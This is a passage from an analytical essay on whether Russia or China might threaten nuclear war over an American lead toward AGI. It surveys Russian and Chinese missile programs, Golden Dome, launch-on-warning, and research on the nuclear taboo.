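In 2007 the Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. Putin instead offered to share a radar that Russia rented in Azerbaijan, and warned that Russia might have to aim missiles at new targets in Europe. When Poland agreed to take the interceptors in August 2008, a senior Russian general, Anatoly Nogovitsyn, said Poland was exposing itself to a strike. He pointed out that Russian doctrine allowed nuclear weapons to be used against allies of nuclear powers in some circumstances. In 2012 the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Makarov, said Russia might attack missile-defence sites pre-emptively if the situation got worse.

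Nogovitsyn's warning was an attempt at nuclear coercion over a defensive technology, so Russia has not always shown restraint. But he threatened the host country, not the United States, and set no deadline. Russia did not put its nuclear forces on alert to back up the threat.

President Barack Obama cancelled the interceptors planned for Poland in September 2009. He wanted better relations with Moscow, but he also cited new intelligence about Iran's missiles and a cheaper alternative, so Russia's warnings were at most one reason among several. The warnings may have changed the system's design, but the United States went on to build bases for smaller interceptors in Romania and Poland, and the Polish one opened in November 2024.

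Russia might similarly threaten countries that host American AI data centres or military sensors. A small country would probably be easier to frighten than the United States, and might gain less from the AI project. But American companies could move the computing elsewhere, and most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States.

### Four ways past a missile shield

On 1 March 2018 Putin told the Russian parliament that nobody had listened to Russia's objections to missile defence, and that other countries should listen now. He then presented several new nuclear weapons, including four meant to reach the United States despite its defences. An ordinary warhead coasts through space on a predictable arc, and the interceptors in Alaska and California try to hit it there. Each of the four weapons avoids those interceptors in a different way.

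**Avangard** is a glider that rides into space on a rocket and then descends into the upper atmosphere, where it can turn. Defenders can't easily predict its target, and it spends little time at the heights where long-range American interceptors work. Ground radars also detect it later than an ordinary warhead because it flies lower. Soviet engineers began working on gliding warheads in the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan was planning a missile shield in space. Russia announced a successful full test in December 2018 and put the first Avangards on duty a year later. Only a few old missiles, in two regiments, carry them. Kristensen and colleagues think the second regiment may not have been fully operational in March 2026.

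**Sarmat** is a very large missile that can probably carry up to ten warheads along with decoys. Putin claims a range of more than 35,000 kilometres. The farthest target on Earth is only about 20,000 kilometres away, so a missile would need that range only to take a longer route, such as over the South Pole. That route would let it approach the United States from the south, while American interceptors mainly guard the northern routes. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the long range matters more for publicity than for fighting a war.

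Sarmat has had two successful flight tests, in April 2022 and May 2026. Arms Control Today's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* counts at least three failures between them, including a launch that ended in an explosion at the test silo in September 2024. Putin said in 2021 that the first regiment would be ready in late 2022, but Russia Matters (2026), a project at Harvard, found that Russia had not deployed the missile by 9 July 2026. The new target is the end of 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026).

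Russia may already have loaded its first Sarmat missile. Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, reports that analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) saw loading equipment around a silo at Uzhur in Siberia in June. They did not see the missile, and one loaded silo would not make a working regiment. The Ukrainian site Telegraf adds that the IISS thinks Russia may be hurrying because the missiles Sarmat replaces are so old. Analysts cited in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Launches updates* likewise see Sarmat mainly as a way to keep a capability Russia already has, so Russia would probably have needed a new heavy missile even without American missile defence.

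**Burevestnik** is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. It is supposed to fly low, stay in the air for many hours and take an unpredictable route around radars and interceptors. Russia started developing it after the United States quit the ABM Treaty, according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*. By 2019 Russia had tested it at least 13 times, and only two of the tests were even partly successful, according to US intelligence and Western analysts cited in *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*. In August 2019 an accident linked to the missile killed five scientists and two soldiers.

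In October 2025 Russia said a Burevestnik cruise missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, and Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the flight, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus. That is an average of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner, so fighter aircraft could catch the missile if it were detected. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported in August that two aircraft used to track missile tests had arrived on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. By March, builders had completed four of the nine suspected launcher garages at a probable base for the missile north of Moscow.

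**Poseidon** is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very large warhead, which would cross an ocean and explode near a coastal city. Missile defences can't intercept it because it never leaves the water. Russia began underwater trials in 2018 and tested it again in October 2025. One submarine that can carry six Poseidons has been in service since 2022, and Russia launched a second in November 2025. Kristensen and colleagues did not think the torpedo was operational in March 2026. Putin said in May that work on Poseidon and Burevestnik was in its final stage.

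Burevestnik and Poseidon would be poor weapons for a surprise attack. A Burevestnik could take half a day to arrive. Even at 100 kilometres an hour, which is fast for a torpedo, a Poseidon would need about 60 hours to cover the 6,000 kilometres from Kamchatka to California. They make more sense as a guarantee of retaliation, so Russia probably built them to keep the United States from attacking or coercing it, whatever else Putin hoped to gain by showing them off.

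### Golden Dome and the end of New START

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger missile defence, now called Golden Dome. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites it as an example of nuclear powers responding to growing risks by strengthening deterrence instead of cooperating. Golden Dome is meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones, partly with interceptors in orbit that would hit them in the first few minutes of flight. Trump said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and be working before his term ends in January 2029. Congress approved about $25 billion that summer, and by the end of 2025 the Space Force had ordered prototypes of the orbital interceptors.

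Orbital interceptors would threaten only some of Russia's new weapons. Large, hot rockets carry both Sarmat's warheads and the Avangard glider at launch, so an interceptor could destroy them before Sarmat releases its decoys or the glider starts to turn. Burevestnik and Poseidon would bypass the interceptors.

But the defence would need a huge number of interceptors, because each one circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and nearly all of them are out of range when a missile takes off. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors. Russia has about 324 land-based intercontinental missiles. Launches from widely separated bases would bring more interceptors within range, but a full Russian attack would still overwhelm 16,000 of them. AI would have to make interceptors much cheaper, as Pimpale expects,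 before Golden Dome could do what Moscow fears.

Russia has mostly responded to Golden Dome with words. In May 2025 it joined China in calling the plan deeply destabilising, though the Kremlin's spokesman also described it as a sovereign matter for the United States. The New START treaty capped Russia and the United States at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same, but he warned that preparations to put interceptors in space could undo the arrangement.

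New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Kristensen and colleagues report that a State Department official afterwards called the treaty a "bad deal" and rejected Putin's offer. Russia has still said it intends to stay within the old limits. It also notified the United States before testing the Sarmat missile in May, according to Dziennik.pl's *Rosyjskie wojsko przeprowadziło test nowego strategicznego pocisku balistycznego*. So when American plans for missile defence became much more ambitious, Moscow tried to trade limits on its own forces for limits on the new system, and its main threat was to build more weapons.

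### If AI moved faster than Russia could build

Russia had a long time to respond to missile defence. Avangard entered service 17 years after the United States left the ABM Treaty, and Burevestnik still isn't ready after almost 25 years. The delays did Russia little harm, because the United States deployed only 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California in that time. If AI helped the United States build an effective shield in five years, weapons that take 20 years to build would arrive far too late.

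Russian industry also seems to be slowing down. Kristensen and colleagues note that Russia's claimed progress in modernising its land-based missiles has stayed at about 90 per cent since 2023, perhaps because factories are busy supplying the war in Ukraine. A new missile submarine has typically taken about eight years to build. Sarmat may eventually fill up to 46 silos, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Upgrade Underway for Russian Silos to Receive New Sarmat ICBM* estimates that finishing all of them could take more than a decade.

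The fastest way for Russia to strengthen its arsenal is to load stored warheads onto missiles and bombers it already has. Kristensen and colleagues think this could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent. Loading the bombers would take hours or days and loading the submarines would take months, but loading all the land-based missiles could take several years. The table shows how much a 60 per cent increase would help if Russia fired all its missile warheads at a defended United States.

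| Share of warheads that the defence misses | Hits from 1,600 warheads | Hits from 2,560 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 256 |
| 5% | 80 | 128 |
| 1% | 16 | 26 |
| 0.1% | about 2 | about 3 |

The extra warheads would offset an improvement in the defence from missing 10 per cent of warheads to missing about 6 per cent, but not a tenfold improvement. Yet even a shield that missed 1 per cent would let through 16 warheads, enough to destroy several large cities. If a first strike had already destroyed 90 per cent of the warheads, only two or three would get through.

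For that reason, a state facing AGI should worry at least as much about a rival finding its missiles as about a rival intercepting them, and Sarmat doesn't make them harder to find. If 46 Sarmats carried ten warheads each, 460 Russian warheads would sit in 46 silos that any spy satellite can see. An attacker could aim two warheads at each silo and use only 92. Russia would then have a strong reason to launch on warning.

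Russia's mobile missiles have some protection against being found. At least five mobile missile divisions have received truck-mounted lasers called Peresvet, possibly to blind satellites passing overhead. In 2023 the commander of Russia's missile forces described a future mobile missile designed for stealth, though he did not mention it in his annual interviews in 2024 or 2025.

American officials said in 2024 that Russia was also developing the ability to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Exploding it could disable large numbers of satellites, including any that search for mobile launchers or carry interceptors. That might be a quick and cheap way to counter a missile shield built with AI. The weapon would also give Russia a new nuclear threat, which might be more believable than a threat against a city because the explosion need not kill anyone on the ground. But the explosion would damage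 Russian and Chinese satellites too, and placing the weapon in orbit would break the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. A satellite that may belong to the programme seemed to be spinning out of control in April 2025.

Even after a sudden leap in AI, Russia would at first have options other than nuclear threats or surrender. Before it had a new missile, it could load more warheads, scatter its mobile launchers and prepare to fire on warning. But Lalwani said in the interview with 80,000 Hours that a very fast takeoff in AI could change the calculation about nuclear deterrence. Russia would be most likely to abandon its old pattern if its leaders expected American AI to overcome even these quick measures within a year or two.

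### Karaganov's case for restoring fear

Some Russians already want to use nuclear weapons more aggressively. Sergei Karaganov, a political scientist who has advised the Kremlin, argued in a June 2023 article about Ukraine that Western governments had lost their fear of nuclear war and that Russia had to restore it. He proposed that Russia lower its threshold for nuclear use, escalate step by step and, if the West did not back down, strike targets in several European countries. He admitted that such a strike would be a terrible moral choice, but he doubted that an American president would sacrifice Boston for Poznań by retaliating.

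Other Russian experts objected. Ivan Timofeev, who runs the Russian International Affairs Council, thought a strike was more likely to bring escalation than a Western retreat, and that Russia would lose the support of friendly countries. At a forum in June 2024, Karaganov asked Putin whether Russia should hold a "nuclear pistol" to the West's temple, and Putin replied that he saw no need. Putin did loosen Russia's nuclear doctrine later that year, which was part of Karaganov's programme, but he did not adopt the proposal for a strike.

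Karaganov's argument would be weaker in a dispute over AGI. A strike on Poland wouldn't destroy any chips in American data centres, and it would give the United States a strong reason to finish both its AI and its missile shield. But he is right that a state can't deter a rival that no longer fears it. The usual reply to Karaganov is that Russia can safely wait, so a Russian leader who thought AI was about to make new missiles useless would take his advice much more seriously.

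## Would China threaten, or build a larger arsenal and faster warning?

China has less reason than Russia to threaten nuclear war over AGI. Most estimates put its best models less than a year behind the American ones, so it can hope to catch up. Its nuclear arsenal has also more than doubled since 2019, which is probably strengthening its deterrent, so the use-it-or-lose-it argument for states with weakening deterrents is less likely to apply. A sudden American lead in AI could change this, and China could then send a nuclear warning without breaking its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

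### From about 290 warheads to about 620

Zhang (2026) points out in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 620 this year. The table compares independent estimates with the Pentagon's. Both 2022 figures come from Popular Science's *A snapshot of the world's nuclear weapons* (2022), and the independent estimates in the next two rows come from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024) and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025).

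| Year | Independent estimate | Pentagon estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | about 290 | low 200s |
| 2022 | over 350 | over 400 |
| 2024 | about 500 | low 600s |
| 2025 | about 600 | – |
| 2026 | about 620 | – |

The two columns are not fully independent, because Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos, many of which may still be empty.

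The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), found that China's warhead production slowed in 2024 but still projects that the country will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) cites an estimate that China added only about 20 in 2025. At that rate, China would have about 700 at the start of 2030. It would have to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by then.

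American forecasts of China's arsenal have been wrong in both directions. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, which proved far too high. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the stockpile to double within a decade, but by its own count the stockpile had roughly tripled by 2024.

In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) argues that the official counts are too low and cites President Trump's remark in October 2025 that China would equal the United States in five years. To match the American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads by then, China would have to build some 600 a year. Kristensen and colleagues think China's existing plutonium and enriched uranium would be enough for only about 1,000 warheads in total. Zhang thinks nuclear material limits China less than many analysts assume, but also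 considers parity out of reach.

### Silos, trucks and submarines

In 2020 China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. Kristensen and colleagues count 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, spaced about three kilometres apart. China is also adding 30 silos elsewhere for the DF-5, an older liquid-fuelled missile. An attacker using two warheads per silo would need 700 to destroy all 350, nearly two-fifths of the roughly 1,800 deployed US warheads. The attacker would have to hit the empty silos too, unless it knew which ones they were.

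The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of widespread loading, though they may have missed it. In early 2024, American intelligence reportedly found that corruption had left some silos with lids that didn't work properly. That spring, temporary covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably so workers could repair the lids.

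China's mobile missiles are harder to find. Nine brigades operate versions of the DF-31, and about 28 launchers carry the newer DF-41. Their crews can shelter in tunnels scattered across mountain ranges, and Kristensen and colleagues think no attacker could stop every crew from retaliating.

China's nuclear-armed submarines are a weaker part of its nuclear force. It has six, each with 12 launch tubes, and they are noisier than American and Russian ones. Their newest missile, the JL-3, flies about 10,000 kilometres, which isn't far enough to reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. To hit even the north-western states, a submarine would have to sail north, probably to the Bohai Sea near Beijing.

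On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. The South China Morning Post's *Nuclear-powered Chinese submarine fires test missile in the Pacific* (2026) calls this the first known test from a Chinese submarine since 1982. But Kristensen and colleagues list several JL-3 tests since 2018, so it was probably only the first that China announced.

Experts disagree about which missile it was. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was the older JL-2, flying its full range of 7,200 kilometres for the first time. Jeffrey Lewis, a researcher at Middlebury College, told reporters it was probably a JL-3, according to the Cypriot news site Philenews. If it was a JL-2, China demonstrated a missile that the Pentagon thinks it has already replaced.

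A Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times' *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) said the test proved that China's submarines could retaliate from anywhere in the western Pacific. The test showed that a missile could leave the water and reach its target area, but not that a noisy submarine could stay hidden from the American navy until it fired.

### How early-warning counterstrike works

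China is also developing what its military calls early-warning counterstrike, its version of launch on warning. The table shows how it might work against an American missile with a flight time of 30 minutes. The first two times come from the Pentagon. The third assumes that radars detect the warheads 5,000 kilometres away and that the warheads travel at about seven kilometres a second.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
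|---|---|
| 1.5 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket |
| 3 to 4 | An alert reaches a Chinese command centre |
| 18 | Ground radars detect the warheads |
| 18 to 25 | Leaders decide, and crews receive the order |
| 25 to 30 | Chinese missiles launch and get clear |
| 30 | American warheads land |

If China's leaders trusted the satellites alone, they would have about 20 minutes to decide, but only about seven if they waited for the radars. A missile from an American submarine in the Pacific could arrive in half the time, which might leave no time to wait for confirmation.

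China has practised parts of this sequence. In December 2024 its forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as they would have to in a real counterstrike. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it within five minutes. The commander would normally have evacuated, but he ordered his men to launch from where they were. It is unclear from the report whether their missiles were nuclear.

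Fast warning matters most for silos, because an attacker already knows where they are. Suppose China has 100 loaded silos and an attacker can destroy 95 per cent of them. About five missiles survive if China waits for the warheads to land, but all 100 get away if it launches in time. Better tracking of hidden launchers wouldn't change this result, so early warning protects China against an AI that can find them. It offers less protection against an AI that can disable the warning satellites or intercept missiles in flight.

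A counterstrike launched on a correct warning would arguably be consistent with China's no-first-use pledge, because the enemy would already have fired. But if the warning were false, China would have started a nuclear war by mistake. Waiting for both satellites and radars to detect an attack makes that much less likely if they fail independently. However, a fault or an intruder in the command centre that combines their data could make both wrong at once.

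For now the risk is probably small in peacetime, because China stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. It would grow in a crisis, when crews mounted the warheads. Xi Jinping may also be reluctant to give his commanders armed missiles. Leaders with only seven minutes to decide must trust the people who send the warning and those who receive the order. Xi has removed much of the leadership of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and in 2023 he put officers from the navy and air force in charge.

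Kristensen and colleagues doubt that any of this proves China has adopted launch on warning as a policy. China may only want to be able to disperse and fire quickly if it has to. The Cipher Brief's *What is the Actual State of China’s Nuclear Force?* mentions reports of a new command centre near Beijing with bunkers that might withstand a nuclear strike. Leaders who expected to survive the first explosions would have less need to decide within minutes whether to launch.

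### Why China is building

Zhang, who relies heavily on Chinese-language sources, thinks China mainly fears that the United States could destroy its missiles on the ground and intercept any that survived. In the 1980s Chinese leaders wanted to be able to hit Soviet cities after a Soviet attack, and they stopped building once they could. That force could do almost nothing to the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and it decided how large a new force would be during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16.

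Other Chinese research makes this fear look reasonable. In 2020 Wu Riqiang of Renmin University published a model of hypothetical Soviet and American first strikes on China's nuclear forces as they stood at various times. He concluded that China's ability to retaliate had been far from assured.

The Pentagon emphasises Taiwan. It thinks Beijing increasingly wants nuclear weapons to keep other countries out of a conventional war, and that China is probably developing warheads with yields below ten kilotons for limited strikes on military targets. Small warheads fit this explanation better than Zhang's, since a country that only wanted to threaten American cities wouldn't need them. The silos fit both explanations, because if China's retaliation were secure, American leaders would also have more to fear from escalating in a war over Taiwan, as the stability-instability paradox describes.

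Some researchers put more weight on status. Tong Zhao, in a study for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), connects the build-up to political ambitions as well as military needs, and asks whether China is still committed to its traditionally limited nuclear goals. Beijing may believe a large arsenal will make Washington treat it with more respect. That could help explain why China shows new missiles at parades, but parades are also an easy way to deter an attack.

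The Rocket Force and the companies that supply it would benefit from a large programme whatever its purpose. Sites linked to missile production and the Rocket Force have grown by about two square kilometres since early 2020, according to a CNN investigation cited by Kristensen and colleagues. The corruption cases show that some people were making money from the work, but not that they persuaded Xi to order it. He has since punished many of them.

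The best-supported explanation for China's buildup is fear that its nuclear forces would not survive a first strike, because this accounts for the silos, the early warning and the longer-range submarine missiles together. Kristensen and colleagues think China probably had several motives, including prestige and improvements to Indian and Russian as well as American forces, but they do not list AI among them.

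The dates also count against AI as a cause. If Zhang is right about 2015–16, Beijing chose the scale of the build-up years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by that month builders had been working on the silo fields for more than two years. Warhead production slowed in 2024 and 2025, while the AI race was speeding up. Nothing in the warhead figures suggests that China is worried about AI, though it could still be, because the slowdown might be due to the purges or to delays to two reactors that could make plutonium.

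### What Chinese strategists write about AI

Chinese specialists write about AI and nuclear weapons, but mostly about dangers nearer than AGI. Lora Saalman, who studies Chinese military writing, argued in 2018 that it was unusually concerned with false negatives, meaning attacks that China's sensors fail to notice. American discussions of AI and early warning tend to focus on false alarms. The difference makes sense because China had few warheads and, at the time, hardly any warning satellites. It suggests that Chinese officers may see AI as a way to detect an American strike, as well as a tool the United States could use to carry one out.

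In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on military AI and found their authors worried about China's poor data, vulnerable networks and AI systems that commanders couldn't trust. Such weaknesses could matter well before anyone develops AGI, because nuclear-armed states are already building AI into their nuclear command systems (Yuan, 2026).

The fear of being found is easier to document in American writing. Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI can now track moving targets, including many missiles and submarines, that militaries couldn't reliably follow until recently. He compares this to a car insurer whose phone app learns how each customer drives. A missile crew also has habits, and its phones, fuel stops and favourite tunnels might give it away. The comparison shows how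 tracking could work, but unlike drivers who choose to install the app, missile crews are trying to hide.

China's AI policy doesn't suggest that its leaders expect a decisive race either. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through the economy and aims for 90 per cent adoption of some kinds of AI by 2030. Beijing also doesn't claim in its arms-control white paper that AI could disarm China. Officials might avoid that claim even if they believed it, because it would reveal a weakness.

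### What a nuclear threat would offer Beijing

By threatening nuclear war over AI, China would move the contest to the area where it is furthest behind the United States. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* reports that Beijing's strategists expect the United States to remain the stronger nuclear power despite China's build-up. They also think China's ships and conventional missiles are beginning to outpace American ones in East Asia. If so, China would want to keep any conflict conventional and regional. Threatening nuclear war would also mean abandoning the pledge it has kept since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first.

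China's leaders have also tended to put pressure on stronger enemies by investing in cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and conventional missiles rather than by making nuclear threats. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham calls this strategic substitution. China's leaders would have several such options in a dispute over AI.

Espionage would help China catch up, which a nuclear threat would not. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI hardware while secretly working with Chinese firms. The Pentagon calls China the most persistent cyber threat to American networks and says a campaign that year, Salt Typhoon, got into several American telephone companies. A stolen model would immediately give China the leader's latest results, but not the chips to run many copies or the skill to build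 the next version.

China has already used **minerals** to win a concession. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. It planned to review sales for making advanced chips or for AI with military uses case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi in South Korea, and each side suspended a measure for a year. China suspended the new controls, and in return the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

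This was compellence over technology, and it worked better than most past nuclear threats. China could carry out the threat gradually and reverse it, and American companies felt the effect within weeks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) describes Chinese leaders as using their control of supply chains as a weapon. But the concession was small and temporary, and Washington tightened its chip controls again in November 2026. This pressure also weakens with use, because every shortage encourages other countries to open mines and refineries.

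**Pressure on Taiwan** could do the most damage to American AI. Taiwanese factories make about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, including most of those that American laboratories use. China's coast guard could stop ships for inspection, or its navy could blockade the island. Existing American data centres would keep running, but new ones would soon run short of chips. China would suffer less from that shortage, since American export controls already keep it from buying many of them.

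A blockade of Taiwan would also be far more likely than the other options to end in nuclear war. The Pentagon thinks China would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if it were losing a war over Taiwan and the Communist Party's survival were at stake. American defence intelligence told Congress this year that China would probably still lose more than it gained by taking the island by force, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. If Chinese leaders came to fear American AGI, they might decide they would lose even more by waiting.

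### If the United States suddenly pulled ahead

China's patience depends on its AI lag staying short. If American laboratories automated most of their own research and blocked China from learning from their models, an eight-month lag might grow to several years. Even then, China would probably have some time. Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb AI much more slowly than the technology changes, so a better model wouldn't immediately make the United States better at hunting missiles. Zhang expects the size of China's arsenal to depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons that Washington actually builds.

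Extra warheads would offset only a limited improvement in American first strikes. Suppose a strike destroyed 90 per cent of China's 620 deployed warheads, leaving 62. If China had 1,000, a strike that destroyed 94 per cent would leave about the same number, 60. But if AI enabled the United States to destroy 99 per cent, only ten would survive.

China's fastest response would be to take its warheads out of storage, which would greatly improve its readiness in days or weeks without new construction. It could load the warheads onto missiles, send mobile launchers out of their bases and prepare to fire on warning. These steps would be a hedge, but also a threat that American satellites could see.

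China could make a nuclear threat without changing its doctrine. In April 2026 it told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would raise its alert level if it came under nuclear threat, to deter an attack. It has never defined a nuclear threat, so Xi could decide that an American system for tracking Chinese missiles was one. China could also fire an unarmed missile into the Pacific, as it did in September 2024 and July 2026. The Pentagon says the Chinese military regards such launches as an option for deterring an enemy during a crisis.

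A raised alert would be easier to believe than an ultimatum about AGI laboratories, because it would protect China even if Washington ignored it. It would also be dangerous, because American officers who saw warheads leaving storage might conclude that China was preparing to attack, and they would know that its missiles would be harder to destroy once crews had finished preparing them. Kristensen and colleagues point out that a larger, safer arsenal might make Chinese leaders less likely to overreact in such a crisis. The build-up could therefore reduce the risk that the United States faces a desperate Chinese threat over AI, even though it increases the damage China could do in a war.

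## How would other states react to a nuclear threat over technology?

Most governments would probably condemn a nuclear threat over AGI, but many would do little to punish it. China and India both spoke out against nuclear use after Russia's threats over Ukraine, but kept trading with Russia. A lagging state that threatened war over AI research would meet the most resistance from America's allies, and might find some sympathy among governments that also fear American dominance. A threat would also damage its diplomatic relations much less than firing a weapon would, because the rule against threats is far weaker than the rule against use.

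### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

In the 1950s many American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them". This didn't happen, and *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) argues that the usual explanation, fear of retaliation, is at best incomplete. The United States held back even in Vietnam, where its enemy had no nuclear weapons.

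Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, describes the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that first use would be wrong, not the record of non-use, and it applies even to a small weapon fired at a remote target. Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the taboo to protest movements, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons. The American government resisted it for years because it wanted to stay free to use the weapons.

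The rival view is that leaders have held back from using nuclear weapons out of prudence, because doing so could have brought retaliation, driven away allies or encouraged other states to use them too. Some scholars describe the result as a tradition in which each state shows restraint because it expects others to. American restraint in Vietnam can fit this view too, since there were few good targets for nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union or China might have responded.

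These explanations imply different reactions from third parties. If most governments hold a real taboo against nuclear use, they should condemn it whoever is responsible. If they are calculating, their reactions should depend on who fired, at whom, and how the strike affects them.

### What people say they would support

Survey experiments give more support to the view based on calculation, at least for the public. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that terrorists were building a nuclear weapon in a deeply buried laboratory, which the United States could destroy with conventional or nuclear weapons. Only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to work, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work.

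In 2015 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed people about a scenario in which Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can invade, which would kill about 20,000 more Americans, or bomb an Iranian city. According to their summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, 56 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion. In another group, 67 per cent preferred a conventional attack that would kill the same number. The gap of 11 percentage points is a rough measure of how much people objected to the nuclear weapon itself. Scientific American reports that about 48 per cent would approve a nuclear strike even if it killed two million people.

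Support for the nuclear strike fell when respondents could choose a settlement instead. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) describes a version of the survey in which Iran's supreme leader would keep a spiritual role but lose his political power. About 41 per cent chose this settlement, and 40 per cent still chose the nuclear strike.

Americans are not unusual in this. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports a similar experiment in four countries. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least, with the French and Americans in between. In each country, a majority or nearly a majority would support nuclear use if it worked better than the alternatives, though support fell as civilian deaths rose.

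In the latest replication, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) varied the number of American soldiers at risk. They surveyed 2,957 Americans, most of them in September 2024. Each group read a different estimate of how many American soldiers would die if the war continued, from 100 to 40,000, or read no estimate. People opposed to nuclear weapons were more accepting of a strike when the projected losses were higher. Even a projected loss of 100 soldiers produced significant support for killing two million Iranians. The respondents were paid volunteers, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, so the survey is better evidence of what changes people's minds than of how many Americans hold each view.

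People answer very differently when asked about a general rule against nuclear strikes rather than a particular war. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83 per cent of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. Many people seem to believe in the prohibition but to be willing to break it to save their own soldiers. That willingness weakens the strongest version of the taboo, in which nuclear use is unthinkable, more than it weakens the claim that governments would condemn another state's nuclear attack.

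*When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz, 2024) tested how people judge other countries' attacks, using three experiments in the United States and one in India that changed only which country launched the nuclear strike. Respondents approved of a strike by an ally or partner about as much as one by their own government, but were less supportive when any other country attacked. The same was true of conventional attacks, so respondents were reacting more to who used force than to the weapon. Schwartz reports in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use, even when a foreign country was responsible. But none of the targets had nuclear weapons, and support would probably be lower if the victim could retaliate with them.

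If governments think like these respondents, they would judge a threat over AI largely by their relations with the state making it. A Russian or Chinese ultimatum would outrage Poland and Japan, while Russia's partners might make excuses for it.

### Why threats are easier to excuse than use

Every nuclear power relies on deterrence, which is a threat to retaliate, so the nuclear taboo can't forbid all threats. As Tannenwald points out, it even allows states to prepare openly for nuclear war, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their weapons until they disarm. In 2005 Tannenwald thought that direct nuclear threats to deter a conventional attack had become practically unthinkable. Russia has made many such threats since 2022, so that part of the norm was weaker than it seemed.

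International law is stricter about threats than governments are. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids using or threatening force against another state's territory or independence, while Article 51 allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The International Court of Justice applied these rules to nuclear weapons in a non-binding advisory opinion in 1996. It said that threatening to use them is illegal in any situation where using them would be illegal.

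The court found that nuclear use would generally break the laws of war. But it could not decide whether use would be unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, which passed on the president's casting vote.

A lagging state would surely quote the passage about survival in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. That would be a poor defence, because the exception covers only self-defence and training an AI model is not an armed attack. A forecast that the model will one day help someone find Russian submarines is even less like one. The state would have a better case if its rival had already broken into its nuclear command network. In practice, the law would mostly affect the threatening state's reputation, since Russia and China can each veto any penalty in the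 UN Security Council. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans nuclear threats outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### What Beijing and New Delhi told Moscow

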